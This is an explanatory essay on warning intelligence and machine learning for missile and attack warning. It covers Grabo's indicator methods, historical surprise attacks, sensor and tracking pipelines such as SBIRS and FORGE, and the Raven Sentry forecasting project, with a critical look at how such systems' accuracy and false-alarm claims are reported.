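# Machine-learning warning of surprise attack and the difficulty of checking its alerts

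## Warning intelligence and the time it leaves

Indications and warning, or warning intelligence, is the branch of intelligence that watches for signs of an attack and tells decision-makers in time for them to act. Its analysts work from fragments, such as a call-up of reservists, a change of radio codes or a bomber unit that has moved forward. Armed forces are now adding machine learning to this work because modern missiles can leave a government only minutes to detect an attack, judge whether it is real and respond. Much of the practice is classified. Public information comes mostly from declassified manuals, professional journals and former officials, and it gives a better account of how warning ought to work than of any system in service.

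The best-known of those former officials is Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, according to the biographical note in her pamphlet *Warning Intelligence* (1987). *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972), which first circulated as a secret document, traces the American effort to about the time of the Berlin blockade of 1948. By early 1949 at least two small groups were compiling signs of Soviet and Chinese military plans. Their reports had so few readers that policymakers probably never saw them. Both groups were gravely worried by the spring of 1950, and in June North Korea attacked the South. Within weeks the agencies formed a joint committee for indications, and in 1954 they gave it a full-time staff, the National Indications Center.

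### Indicators and Grabo's method

The basic tool is the indicator list. An indicator is an observable step that an attacker would probably have to take, such as fuelling missiles or issuing ammunition. An indication is evidence that somebody has taken that step. Grabo (2002), in an unclassified abridgement of the handbook, insisted on keeping the two apart, and she counted almost anything as a possible indication, including the absence of something normally present. Analysts compile the list from what any army must do before it fights, the doctrine of the country concerned and that country's conduct in earlier crises.

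Indicator lists are poor guides to when an attack will come. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border on 7 and 8 May and waited there for more than three months. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to return it. In 1956, the whole sequence took a few days before the Soviet army put down the Hungarian revolt. Coverage is also a problem, because even a great mobilisation involves a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and Grabo expected the best collection system to detect a smaller fraction still.

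Grabo's method puts most of the work after collection. She divided warning into five stages: collect the raw data; pick out the items that may bear on the enemy's intentions; establish what is happening, such as whether scattered reports add up to a mobilisation; judge what those facts suggest the enemy will do; and present the judgement to a policymaker or commander. Memory matters as much as speed in the middle stages, because a report that looked worthless in March may explain one that arrives in June. There may be fewer new signs in the last ten days before an attack than in the preceding weeks, so an analyst who reads only the latest reports can conclude that the danger is receding while it grows. In Grabo's experience, ticking off items on a list had never produced a warning. She gave great weight to military build-ups, since states rarely pay for a large and sudden concentration of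 force without expecting to use it.

In a Cold War experiment, *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tried to quantify expert judgement of warning indicators, using 28 of the 123 on the National Indications Center's list. Five people with experience of warning scored each indicator against seven kinds of hostile action, from premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The scale ran from +2, strong evidence for that kind of action, to −2, strong evidence against it. The five agreed closely on many indicators, and much of their disagreement on others disappeared once they had settled what the seven descriptions meant. A computer analysis of the average scores for eight indicators clearly separated general war from limited war but barely distinguished limited war from guerrilla war. The scores recorded experts' beliefs about how an attacker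 would behave, so their agreement did not prove those beliefs correct.

### When an alert becomes a warning

An alert is the output of a detection system, such as a message that radar has found something on a threatening course. A warning is a person's or organisation's judgement, passed to a decision-maker, that an attack is likely or has begun. Grabo holds that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it and knows he has been warned.

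The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 shows how a correct alert can fail to become a warning when nobody verifies it. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article on the US Army War College's website, recounts that Army radar operators on Oahu detected a group of aircraft at 7:02 in the morning, about an hour before the attack, and reported it. The lieutenant on duty took the aircraft for American B-17 bombers and told the operators to disregard them, without radioing the aircraft to check. Verification means checking an alert, or an innocent explanation for it, against evidence that does not depend on the system that raised the alert.

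Specialists also divide warning into strategic and tactical, but they disagree on how to distinguish the two. Grabo defines strategic warning as the earliest possible judgement that an attack is probable, perhaps weeks or months ahead. Her tactical warning, strictly defined, comes from radar or other sensors when the attacking forces are already on their way. Davis (2002), in a paper for the CIA's Kent Center, used "tactical" for the when, where and how of a particular incident and "strategic" for a change in the general level or character of a threat. Copple places tactical warning in the final days before a war, so he includes the field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border in February 2022. Under Grabo's strict definition, the hospitals would be strategic warning because the attack had not yet started. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found so little consensus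 in the literature and among practitioners that he recommended phasing out both terms.

Davis described a real trade-off behind the dispute over words. Analysts who wait for proof will usually warn too late, but those who warn early, without hard evidence, may not persuade anyone and risk a reputation for false alarms. Sensors that detect a launch provide much firmer evidence than a list of preparations, but by then most of the time to respond has gone.

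### The dispute over unambiguous warning

Military planners have long hoped to escape this trade-off through "unambiguous warning", a sign of coming war so clear that nobody could mistake it. Copple sat in on a planning session where an officer proposed that the plan define the term. Everyone agreed, but each officer then offered a definition that the others rejected. After more than 90 minutes they were no closer to agreement and, if anything, further apart. This anecdote covers only one meeting, but the historical cases in the article support the same conclusion.

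Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israel counted on 48 hours of clear warning, enough to mobilise its reserves. Its intelligence services used an informal checklist called "the Concept", according to which Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a deep counterattack. They therefore watched Egyptian airfields for signs of the bombing campaign that would open a war under Egyptian doctrine. But Egypt had judged Israel's air defences too strong and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal first. Years of annual exercises had made troop concentrations there look routine, and shortly before the attack Egypt announced the release of 20,000 reservists. Israel ordered a partial call-up on the morning the war began. Its analysts had plenty of accurate observations, but they interpreted them using a checklist for a different kind of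 attack.

Even a correct, early warning may fail to convince. American and British intelligence services warned of the Russian invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, yet it still surprised Germany and France, which, according to Copple, had refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. Such a case is hard to classify as a success or a failure, and Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum between the two.

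Copple's remedy is to write military plans that start from ambiguous warning instead of waiting for certainty. But Davis pointed out that troops, money and leaders' attention committed to a threat that never materialises are unavailable for one that does. Davis also observed that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of successful warnings. The lessons therefore come mainly from failures, which cannot show how often the same ambiguous signs were followed by no attack.

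### How much time an attack leaves

During the Cold War, Ramsey and Boerner expected tactical warning to give US forces a few hours at most, "and probably much less". *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2021), a paper for the research organisation MITRE, describes hypersonic missiles (faster than five times the speed of sound) that hit targets hundreds to thousands of miles away within minutes of launch.

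Simple mechanics gives a rough idea of how many minutes. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its course, like a thrown stone. On the path that needs the least launch speed, and over flat ground, its flight time is

t = √(2R / g)

where R is the distance and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 500 kilometres this comes to about 320 seconds. The curvature of the Earth adds very little at that range, about a tenth at 2,000 kilometres and about a third at 10,000. An attacker can shorten the flight by choosing a flatter path, which takes a more powerful missile.

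A hypersonic missile travelling at exactly five times the speed of sound covers about 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude, so it takes ten minutes to travel 900 kilometres. A ballistic missile would cover that distance in under eight minutes. Faster hypersonic weapons narrow or reverse the gap, but their speed is only part of the concern. Convery also mentions their flight paths and manoeuvrability, which make them harder to detect, so the defender may notice them later and have less time to respond.

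In a cyberattack, once an intruder has placed malicious code in a network, the damage can follow the command too quickly for anyone to deliberate. Useful warning has to come from signs of the intrusion itself, which may have begun much earlier.

Flight time is also far more than a decision-maker gets. Decision time is what remains for judging and choosing after the other stages have taken their share:

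decision time = flight time − (detection + processing + assessment + communication + execution)

Suppose a missile takes ten minutes, or 600 seconds, to reach its target. In this example, which uses invented round figures, sensors need 60 seconds to detect the missile, computers and operators need 60 to process the data, analysts need 120 to assess the result, the chain of command needs 120 to pass it on, and carrying out a response takes 120. These steps take 480 seconds in total, which leaves 120 for the decision. If software cuts processing from 60 seconds to 5, the decision-maker has 175.

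A commander can use the extra 55 seconds to check the alert, for example by finding out whether a second kind of sensor has detected the same thing. The commander can also use them to act sooner, in which case the alert gets no more scrutiny than before. How much the extra time matters depends on the flight time. The table applies the same invented stages to four calculated flight times.

| Illustrative attack | Flight time | Decision time, processing in 60 s | Decision time, processing in 5 s |
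|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 10,000 km | 1,930 s | 1,450 s | 1,505 s |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile, 2,000 km | 700 s | 220 s | 275 s |
| Hypersonic missile at five times the speed of sound, 900 km | 600 s | 120 s | 175 s |
| Short-range ballistic missile, 500 km | 330 s | none (150 s short) | none (95 s short) |

Faster processing adds about 4 per cent to the decision time against the intercontinental missile and nearly 50 per cent against the hypersonic one. The short-range missile lands before the stages are complete, with or without the software. A defender facing it has to shorten the human stages as well, decide on the response in advance, or get warning before the launch.

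### Machine learning and the case for speed

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers start with training data, which are past examples, often with known answers. These might be satellite images in which people have marked the missile launchers. A program adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs match the answers as closely as possible. The model then gives each new image a score, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold people have chosen. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer real cases but raises more false alarms (alerts when there is no attack). A score of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90 per cent chance that the alert is true.

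Ramsey and Boerner's judges set their weights by opinion, whereas a model learns its weights from examples. Learning from examples is clearly better when there are many of them, as with pictures of vehicles, but surprise attacks are few, and each differs from the last.

Grabo saw this difficulty in 1972, though she disclaimed any expertise in computing. She argued that computers suit measurable, repetitive problems, and that strategic warning is neither measurable nor repetitive. Whoever chose the data to enter would shape the answer, and a clever deception might fool a quantitative method more easily than an alert analyst. She thought computers were obviously useful for handling the flood of sensor data just before an attack, when decisions cannot wait. The computers she knew were primitive, and later projects such as Raven Sentry, which forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, have applied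 machine learning to the kind of warning she thought least suited to computers. Her point about deception still applies, because a model trained on Egyptian practice up to 1972 would also have relied on activity at the airfields.

Convery argued in 2021 that intelligence must move faster because fast weapons shorten the time for a decision, and an enemy who automates command and targeting shortens it further. The data are also growing faster than the workforce. A former director of the US agency for satellite imagery estimated that examining twenty years of commercial images by hand would take eight million analysts. If people must review everything, intelligence delays decisions and the faster side takes the initiative. Convery concluded that commanders will have to trust machines with some decisions, and Cortney Weinbaum and John Shanahan likewise predicted responses at machine speed.

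The paper's main evidence is Project Convergence, a 2020 Army trial in which, by the Army's account, artificial intelligence cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Convery grants that this was one engagement in a test environment, and a person still approved the shot. The task was also to find and strike a target in a battle already under way, which is a different problem from deciding whether a war has started.

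Convery argues that analysts will come to trust the machine through experience. They will compare their own results with the machine's in peacetime, find it reliable, and have less need to question it, much as drivers have come to rely on satellite navigation. The analogy is weak for warning because a driver finds out at the end of every trip whether the directions were right, while an analyst watching for a surprise attack may go a whole career without seeing one. Peacetime comparison can show that a model finds launchers as well as people do, but it gives much less assurance that the model would recognise the start of a war.

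Slow processing was not the main problem in two large surprise attacks since 2021. The governments that misjudged Russia in 2022 had months of warning. Copple recounts that Israeli intelligence officers had the plan for the Hamas attack of October 2023 and dismissed it as unrealistic 14 months ahead. Faster software would have delivered the same report to these sceptical officers. But both cases concern the long period before an attack, and Convery's argument is strongest for the minutes after a launch, when a minute saved in processing can be a large share of the time available.

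## How missile sensors and machine learning produce an alert in seconds

A missile-warning alert begins when a satellite detects heat that could be a rocket's exhaust. The exhaust of a large rocket is hot enough to detect from 36,000 kilometres above the Earth. Software then has to work out whether the heat comes from a missile, what kind of missile it is and where it will land. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the alert. The US Space Force, which operates the American system, does not publish its thresholds or code, but the physics and the standard tracking methods are in textbooks, and officials and contractors have described parts of the software. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the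 results.

### From a hot spot to a track

In 1970, the United States launched the first satellite of its Defense Support Program, which watched for this heat. The Space Force retired the program's last two satellites in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) remains in use while contractors build its successors. RTX (2026) announced in April that its Raytheon business had delivered the second sensor for the next series and that the first new satellite was complete.

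An infrared sensor repeatedly measures the brightness of each small patch, or pixel, of its view. Rule-based software estimates each pixel's expected brightness from its neighbours and its recent readings, then lists the time and position of any pixel that exceeds the estimate by a set margin. A neural network (a machine-learning model made of many simple connected units) can examine a series of images together and detect a faint moving source that never exceeds the margin in any single image. It may also flag patterns that only resemble a moving source.

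The atmosphere causes part of the delay. Rocket exhaust radiates strongly at wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. The lower atmosphere therefore blocks much of the ground's heat at those wavelengths, which makes a missile easier to pick out once it is high up. But the same absorption hides the missile until it has climbed through the thickest air and cloud, and faster software cannot shorten that wait.

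False alarms must come mainly from things that persist or move as a real heat source does, because software can filter out almost all random noise. Suppose a sensor measures each of its million pixels once a second. If the margin is five standard deviations (five times the typical size of the random fluctuations), noise will push a pixel over it about 2.9 times in every ten million measurements, or roughly 1,000 times an hour. If the software also requires a hot pixel in the same or an adjoining place in each of the next two measurements, noise alone will pass the test less than once in ten thousand years.

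Missile-warning satellites also pick up many other sources of heat and light. Albon mentions that the old satellites detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Gas flares and aircraft engines give off heat too, and sunlight reflected from high clouds misled the Soviet warning system in 1983. Older software uses maps of permanent hot places and calculates where the Sun's reflection will fall. A machine-learning model can learn from labelled recordings how, for example, the flicker of a fire differs from the steady climb of a missile, but it is less dependable in regions or seasons the recordings did not cover. Either method can discard a real launch beside a fire.

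Next the software joins detections into tracks. A track is a series of detections attributed to one moving object, with an estimate of its speed and direction. The standard method predicts where the object should be at the next measurement, looks for a detection nearby and corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the sensor is more precise than the prediction. If the prediction puts the missile 50 kilometres from its launch site, the sensor puts it at 54 and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 52. This works well for one missile in a clear sky. When several fly close together, the software may assign a detection to the wrong missile, merge two missiles into one track or split one missile into two tracks. A model trained on earlier salvos can improve the matching, but if it fails, it miscounts the missiles,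 and their number is one of the main things a government would want to know.

### Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks

*Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel were following more than 6,500 possible missile events a month in 2023, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These two figures imply only five or six real events a month, but more than 180 rockets were launched toward orbit in 2022, about 15 a month. Either "real event" means something narrower than "launch" or the two figures count different things, so the ratio is best read as a rough indication.

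A Space Force team won an internal competition in 2022 with a plan to remove many of these tracks by machine learning, and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman developed the software. After the existing programs have formed a track, the software's algorithms classify it as real or false from dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. Sodders reports that a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. At the quoted ratio, operators would still face 240 false tracks for every real one.

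Losing no real tracks is the more important result, but its strength depends on how many real tracks the study contained, and Sodders gives only the total of 100,000 real and false tracks. When a test of n real tracks produces no misses, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, if the test cases are independent and resemble future ones. If the study had the usual mixture of 1,200 false tracks to one real, only about 83 tracks were real, and the miss rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent, or one missile in 28. If it had 10,000 real tracks, the limit would be 0.03 per cent.

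Accounts of what happens to a doubtful track also differ. Sodders describes a system that reduces the number of false events shown to operators. In January 2024, John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the software would mark a track as probably false but still show it to the operator, who would decide. An operator can correct a wrong label on a visible track, but if the software removes the track, a real missile could disappear from the screen and the operator would have no reason to look for it.

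Stengel also explained that the problem will grow because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. The developers also have to keep adding new foreign weapons to the filter's training data as they appear.

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that SBIRS ground stations would start using it that year. There seems to be no public confirmation that they did. In November 2026, Agahi was still describing it as a project Northrop had been developing in 2024, which could help operators "if successful".

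### Identifying the missile

Once a track looks real, the software tries to identify the missile. It can use the brightness of the exhaust, how long the motor burns and how quickly the object accelerates. It then gives a likely type, or a shortlist with a score for each. Rule-based software compares the measurements with a library of known missiles. Karen Casey, an engineer on an early Raytheon prototype for the US ground system, told Fox News that the company was building in two kinds of AI. "Deterministic" AI would match incoming data against known patterns, and "non-deterministic" AI would do further analysis and, in effect, make decisions.

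A trained classifier can weigh many small differences that an engineer would struggle to write down as rules. But a classifier built to distinguish ten known missiles will normally label an eleventh as one of the ten, and may give that label a high score. Developers can add an "unknown" category, though they have few examples to train it on. Some space rockets are converted intercontinental missiles, and the two can look almost the same for the first minutes of flight.

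Knowing a missile's type does not establish whether its launch is an attack, because a test and the first shot of a war can use the same missile from the same base. Agahi writes that software may detect a launch well, but judging whether it is a threat requires knowledge of the political and military situation.

### Confirmation by a different kind of sensor

Operators guard against infrared errors by confirming a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust, while ground-based radars send out radio waves and time the echo from its body. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a rocket's exhaust in satellite data, but it does not produce a radar echo. In 2025, Space Operations Command, which ran missile warning for the Space Force, had three groups of infrared satellites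 and two types of ground radar.

The satellites normally report first. Their track shows roughly where the missile is going, so operators know which radar should detect it and when. They then check whether that radar has found an object in the expected place and direction of travel, and whether both sensors are working. If the radar finds nothing, that is evidence of a false alarm, because a working radar should detect a real missile once it comes into range. The detailed rules for what counts as confirmation are not public.

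Older radar software looks for echoes stronger than a threshold and keeps those whose motion fits a missile's path. Machine learning can help tell a warhead from decoys or pieces of the spent rocket by small changes in the echo, but it can fail if the attacker uses a new decoy or jams the radar. The United States has been adding radars, including the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which Combat Forces Command accepted for operations on 4 December 2025.

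Radar confirmation takes time because the Earth is round. A ground radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon. The distance at which a missile first rises above the horizon is approximately

d = √(2 × 6,371 × h)

where h is the missile's height, 6,371 is the Earth's radius and all distances are in kilometres. A missile 100 kilometres up comes into view from about 1,100 kilometres away. For the highest flights an exact calculation is better, and the table uses one for the intercontinental missile. It assumes that the missile takes the path needing the least launch speed and that the radar detects anything above its horizon.

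| Illustrative attack | Position of radar | Earliest radar detection after launch | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, 10,000 km | At the target | 1,260 s | 670 s |
| Intercontinental missile, 10,000 km | 3,000 km closer to the launch site | 625 s | 1,305 s |
| Hypersonic missile at five times the speed of sound, 900 km, flying 30 km up | At the target | 190 s | 410 s |

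Moving the radar forward brings confirmation more than ten minutes earlier, a far larger gain than faster processing could offer. Even so, any alert about the intercontinental missile in its first ten minutes rests on infrared alone. Software may display that alert seconds after the satellite data arrive, but there are no radar data yet to confirm it. Radar can confirm the launch of a short-range missile much sooner. If the missile is fired from 500 kilometres away, a radar at the target can detect it once it is about 20 kilometres up, usually in the first minute or so of a flight that lasts less than six minutes.

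Dual phenomenology confirms that a physical object is flying on a certain course, but not who ordered the launch or whether the missile carries a nuclear warhead. How much a detection by the second sensor raises the estimated probability of an attack depends on how rare attacks are and whether the two sensors can be wrong for the same reason.

### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion combines the infrared and radar tracks into one picture. Rule-based software treats the tracks as the same object if their positions, times and speeds agree within each sensor's known errors. It then gives more weight to the more precise measurement. A machine-learning system can also take in less structured data, such as images or written intelligence reports, and produce a single score.

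Fusing sensor results into one score makes them easier to read, but it can hide how much evidence lies behind the score. A score of 0.9 might come from two sensors that agree or from one sensor with a very strong signal, and only the first satisfies dual phenomenology. Operators therefore need to see each sensor's result as well as the combined score. Fusion is also vulnerable to common-cause error, in which one fault affects several apparently separate sources. For example, a wrong clock in shared software could shift both sensors' tracks at once.

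Agahi also mentions using machine learning at this stage to check sensor readings for patterns typical of broken equipment. This could be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. It would work best on faults that resemble earlier ones.

### Predicting where the missile will land

After its motor stops, a ballistic missile coasts, and software can calculate where it will land from its position, speed and direction. The result is an area, because every measurement has some error. A 1 per cent error in speed moves the predicted landing point by about 10 kilometres for a missile with a range of 500 kilometres, and by about 430 kilometres for one with a range of 10,000 kilometres.

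While the motor is burning, the prediction is much less certain because nobody outside the attacking force knows when the burn will end. If the 500-kilometre missile reaches only 90 per cent of its full speed, it will fly about 405 kilometres. Early alerts therefore have to cover a large area, which shrinks as the sensors collect more data. A machine-learning model can narrow the area sooner if it has records of where earlier missiles of that type landed when fired from the same place. The prediction will be less accurate if the attacker chooses a new target or the missile can manoeuvre.

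Israel reportedly uses this approach for its public alerts. According to Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn*, an account of the 2026 war with Iran, the military's system holds records of roughly 60,000 flight paths of missiles and drones launched towards Israel since 7 October 2023. Each record gives the launch site, time, altitude and speed, and details of where the missile or drone landed. The records also include weather, road traffic, the level of protection in the area and the positions of schools and interceptor batteries.

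The software advises Home Front Command, the military body responsible for civil defence, on whom to warn and when. Data on traffic and schools presumably helps with this advice, since traffic and schools can have little effect on where a missile falls. Ynetnews reports that the software processes the data in fractions of a second, sometimes before a launch has happened.

The outlet also reports that alerts in 2026 arrived earlier and predicted impact areas far more precisely than in the war with Iran eight months before. It quotes Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, who described a system that constantly learns and improves. Such improvement is plausible with so much data, but the account gives no figures for the gain in lead time or accuracy, and it does not separate the contribution of machine learning from that of better sensors or changed rules for sounding the sirens.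 To measure the improvement, an evaluator would need the time from alert to impact, the share of warned areas that were in danger, and the number of dangerous impacts in places that received no alert. The last figure is needed because a system can look more precise by warning fewer people.

Frequent missile attacks give Israel real outcomes to check its predictions against, which designers of nuclear warning lack. Each missile fired at the country lands or is intercepted within minutes, and engineers can compare the outcome with the prediction and retrain the model. Interception makes the record less complete, because engineers can only calculate where a destroyed missile would have landed.

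Developers of nuclear warning systems have no record of real nuclear missile attacks to train a model on. They can use data from missile tests and space launches to train it to recognize a launch, and they can simulate a large nuclear salvo. But a simulation relies on its designers' assumptions about how the enemy would behave, and most test launches involve one missile from a familiar site in peacetime, often after a public notice.

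Even 60,000 flight paths may include few from the most dangerous missiles. Much of the fire at Israel after October 2023 was short-range rockets from Gaza and Lebanon, so long-range Iranian missiles are probably a small part of the total. A model that is accurate on the rockets could still be inaccurate on these missiles.

### FORGE, the American ground system

In the United States, much of the processing now takes place in the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE. It receives data from SBIRS and can take in data from newer satellites in several orbits. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the hardware in April 2024 and the main data-processing software on 23 September 2025. In the last step, the system provides early warning and notices of attack to American forces, allies and partner countries, according to *Acquiring Minds Episode 14*, a Space Force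 video (Fountaine, Isler and Kane, 2026).

It is unclear how much of FORGE is machine learning. Space Operations Command promised greater speed and accuracy in its announcement but did not mention artificial intelligence. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, claimed to have put artificial intelligence "throughout the stack", meaning at every level of the software. It said this had greatly increased the system's sensitivity and allowed it to detect more missiles sooner. The two statements are compatible, since a contractor has more reason than a military command to advertise its methods. Neither includes a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of seconds saved.

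The missing false-alarm rate matters because a system can detect faint missiles sooner simply by using a lower threshold, which also produces more false tracks. To show a real improvement, SciTec would have to report the detection and false-alarm rates at the same threshold. The Space Force has had a chance to measure both. According to Space War, it tested FORGE on real events alongside the older systems before one of the deliveries.

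The sensors feeding FORGE are changing as well. Firefly Aerospace says the system has begun to use data from an experimental satellite with a wide field of view, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. A much larger group of missile-tracking satellites in low orbit is behind schedule and over its first cost estimates, according to GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026). When the new satellites arrive, engineers will have to retest models trained on SBIRS recordings, because the new images will differ from those recordings.

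### The request for an alert within five seconds

*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a request from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of missile and space threats. Companies' responses were due on 24 September 2026. The numbers in the request are requirements that no system has yet been shown to meet.

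The software must have a result ready for display or query within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. This limit excludes the missile's climb through the clouds, the sensor's processing, the transmission of data to the software and everything people do afterwards. The three-second difference between the required and preferred times is half of one per cent of the ten-minute missile flight in the earlier example.

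The Defense Innovation Unit expects a normal data flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. The normal rate is roughly that of a single high-definition video stream, which is very little for a system meant to combine live video, radar and satellite images. Other computers would probably have to do much of the work first, reducing the raw data to tracks and short extracts, and the time they need would not count towards the five seconds.

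Each alert must carry a confidence score, and the software must show its reasoning and the origin of its data. Companies must also supply documents that let the government evaluate the models and their training and test data. Military Times reported that contractors should demonstrate large gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but the request lists such evidence among the "differentiators", features that make one bid more attractive than another. A demonstrated ability to test the model on realistic cases is also a differentiator. A bidder could therefore meet the listed requirements without first showing that alerts scored at 0.9 are true nine times in ten.

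The companies will demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment. This should be enough to measure delay, which requires only data of the right size and format. It is a weaker test of accuracy, because the most relevant recordings of foreign missiles are likely to be secret.

The alerts must support three ways of working. An "analyst in the loop" usually means that a person must examine the alert before anything else happens. With a "human on the loop", the process continues unless a supervisor stops it. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to other software, and the Defense Innovation Unit asks for direct machine-to-machine connections that can drive automated command and control. Automated command and control covers anything from pointing another sensor at the missile to preparing a weapon, and the unit's request does not specify which actions would be automatic.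 Pointing a radar automatically would help operators obtain the second kind of evidence, but for a distant launch, an automatic military response within five seconds would come minutes before a radar could supply that evidence.

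## How machine learning warns of an attack hours or days ahead

Machine learning can also look for signs of an attack before anyone fires a weapon. The software searches for changes in ordinary activity, such as road traffic, that resemble those before earlier attacks. A well-documented example is Raven Sentry, which a US-led team built in Afghanistan to forecast insurgent attacks on provincial and district government centres. It ran full-time from October 2020 until the war ended in August 2021.

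Spahr (2024), who describes the project in *Raven Sentry*, was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate at the coalition's headquarters in Kabul from July 2019 to July 2020. As troops withdrew, the coalition lost informants, surveillance aircraft and analysts, and insurgents took advantage of the gaps. The directorate put its best data specialists in the special operations headquarters and hired engineers from a commercial company. The specialists also worked shifts on the operations floor, so they knew the people who would use the warnings.

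### Turning past attacks into indicators

The team began much as Grabo would have, by breaking past attacks into indicators. One analyst had already built attack templates with Lester Grau of the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, using patterns dating back to the Soviet war of the 1980s. Some recent attacks matched Soviet-era ones in place, time of year and weapons. The analysts listed signs such as activity at old staging areas, unusual behaviour at police bases, and residents closing markets early or avoiding mosques. Afghan partners added signs the Americans would have missed.

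A large attack needed several preparations close together in time, but the signs were faint and scattered over a wide area. To train the software to find them, the team used three unclassified databases of past attacks. Press reports supplied the date and place of each attack. Analysts searched commercial satellite images and social media posts from the several weeks before it. They looked at nearby mosques, religious schools, meeting places and insurgent routes and labelled what they found, doing much of this by hand in spreadsheets. Social media helped occasionally but was less consistent and less precise than the images.

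Records of this kind mostly cover attacks that took place and reached the news. They leave out attacks that insurgents prepared and then abandoned, although the preparations might look the same from a satellite. A model needs examples of these, as well as ordinary quiet weeks, to learn when signs of preparation do not lead to an attack. Spahr does not describe how the team chose its examples without attacks.

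### How several anomalies produced a warning

After training, Raven Sentry monitored news reports, map data and 17 commercial sources of geographic data. It located activity on a grid of one-kilometre squares. Afghanistan covers about 650,000 square kilometres, so the team concentrated on the areas around government centres to keep the work manageable.

The software looked for anomalies (departures from normal activity) among insurgents, friendly forces and civilians, such as movement along a known infiltration route or a planned political gathering that might become a target. It also used what the team called influence data sets, which covered conditions that raised or lowered the estimated risk but were not in themselves signs of an attack. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 degrees Celsius), the Moon was less than 30 per cent lit and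 there was no rain. The Moon is that dim on about 11 nights of every lunar month, and most of those nights pass without an attack on any given town.

It usually took several anomalies, often with conditions that favoured an attack, to push the risk over the warning threshold. The formula is not public, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the threshold is 10 points. Movement on an infiltration route adds 4, early market closures add 3 and a political gathering adds 2, for a total of 9. If a dark, warm and dry night multiplies the total by 1.2, the score rises to 10.8 and the system issues a warning.

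Several anomalies are strong evidence only if they have separate causes. A religious holiday, for example, could close the markets, change mosque attendance and fill the roads on the same day. Analysts kept adjusting the model by marking the signs they considered most important. They also tuned it as doctors tune a cancer screening test, accepting some false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

### What "70 per cent accuracy" could mean

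In October 2020 the analysts judged that Raven Sentry was about 70 per cent accurate and ready for use. Spahr does not define accuracy, and different definitions can give very different results for the same system. Suppose a system makes one forecast for each of 20 government centres in each of ten 12-day periods, for a total of 200 forecasts. Attacks occur in 20 of the 200 cases. The system issues 30 warnings, and attacks follow 14 of them.

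| Possible meaning of accuracy | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that had a warning | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Share of warnings followed by an attack | 14 / 30 | 47% |
| Share of all forecasts that were correct | (14 + 164) / 200 | 89% |

A system that never issued a warning would be correct in 180 of the 200 cases, or 90 per cent, and would be useless.

The length of the forecast period matters too. In one example, Raven Sentry forecast a likely attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. If attacks on a place occur at random, once every T days on average, the chance of at least one in a 12-day period is

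p = 1 − e^(−12/T)

This is 33 per cent for a place attacked once a month on average and 70 per cent for one attacked every ten days. In the second place, a warning issued at random would be right as often as Raven Sentry supposedly was. To judge the system, an evaluator would have to compare it with a simple forecast from past attack rates or with experienced analysts working without it, but Spahr reports neither comparison.

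The model was meant to give at least 48 hours' notice of an attack. In testing, it responded to more than 41 attacks in five historically violent provinces, and in most cases it gave more than 48 hours' notice. Spahr does not report how many attacks it missed, how many false alarms it raised, or whether the team tested it on attacks that were not in its training data.

The system also forecast casualties, but its confidence intervals may have been too narrow. Spahr gives an example of 41 deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 55. This is close to the range of about 28 to 54 that chance alone would produce if every death were an independent event. Deaths in an attack are not independent, since a single bomb may kill dozens of people or nobody, so the realistic range is probably much wider.

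Operators used the forecasts to direct surveillance and strike aircraft. If insurgents saw an aircraft and called off their attack, a correct warning would look like a false alarm, so the system may have been more accurate than it seemed.

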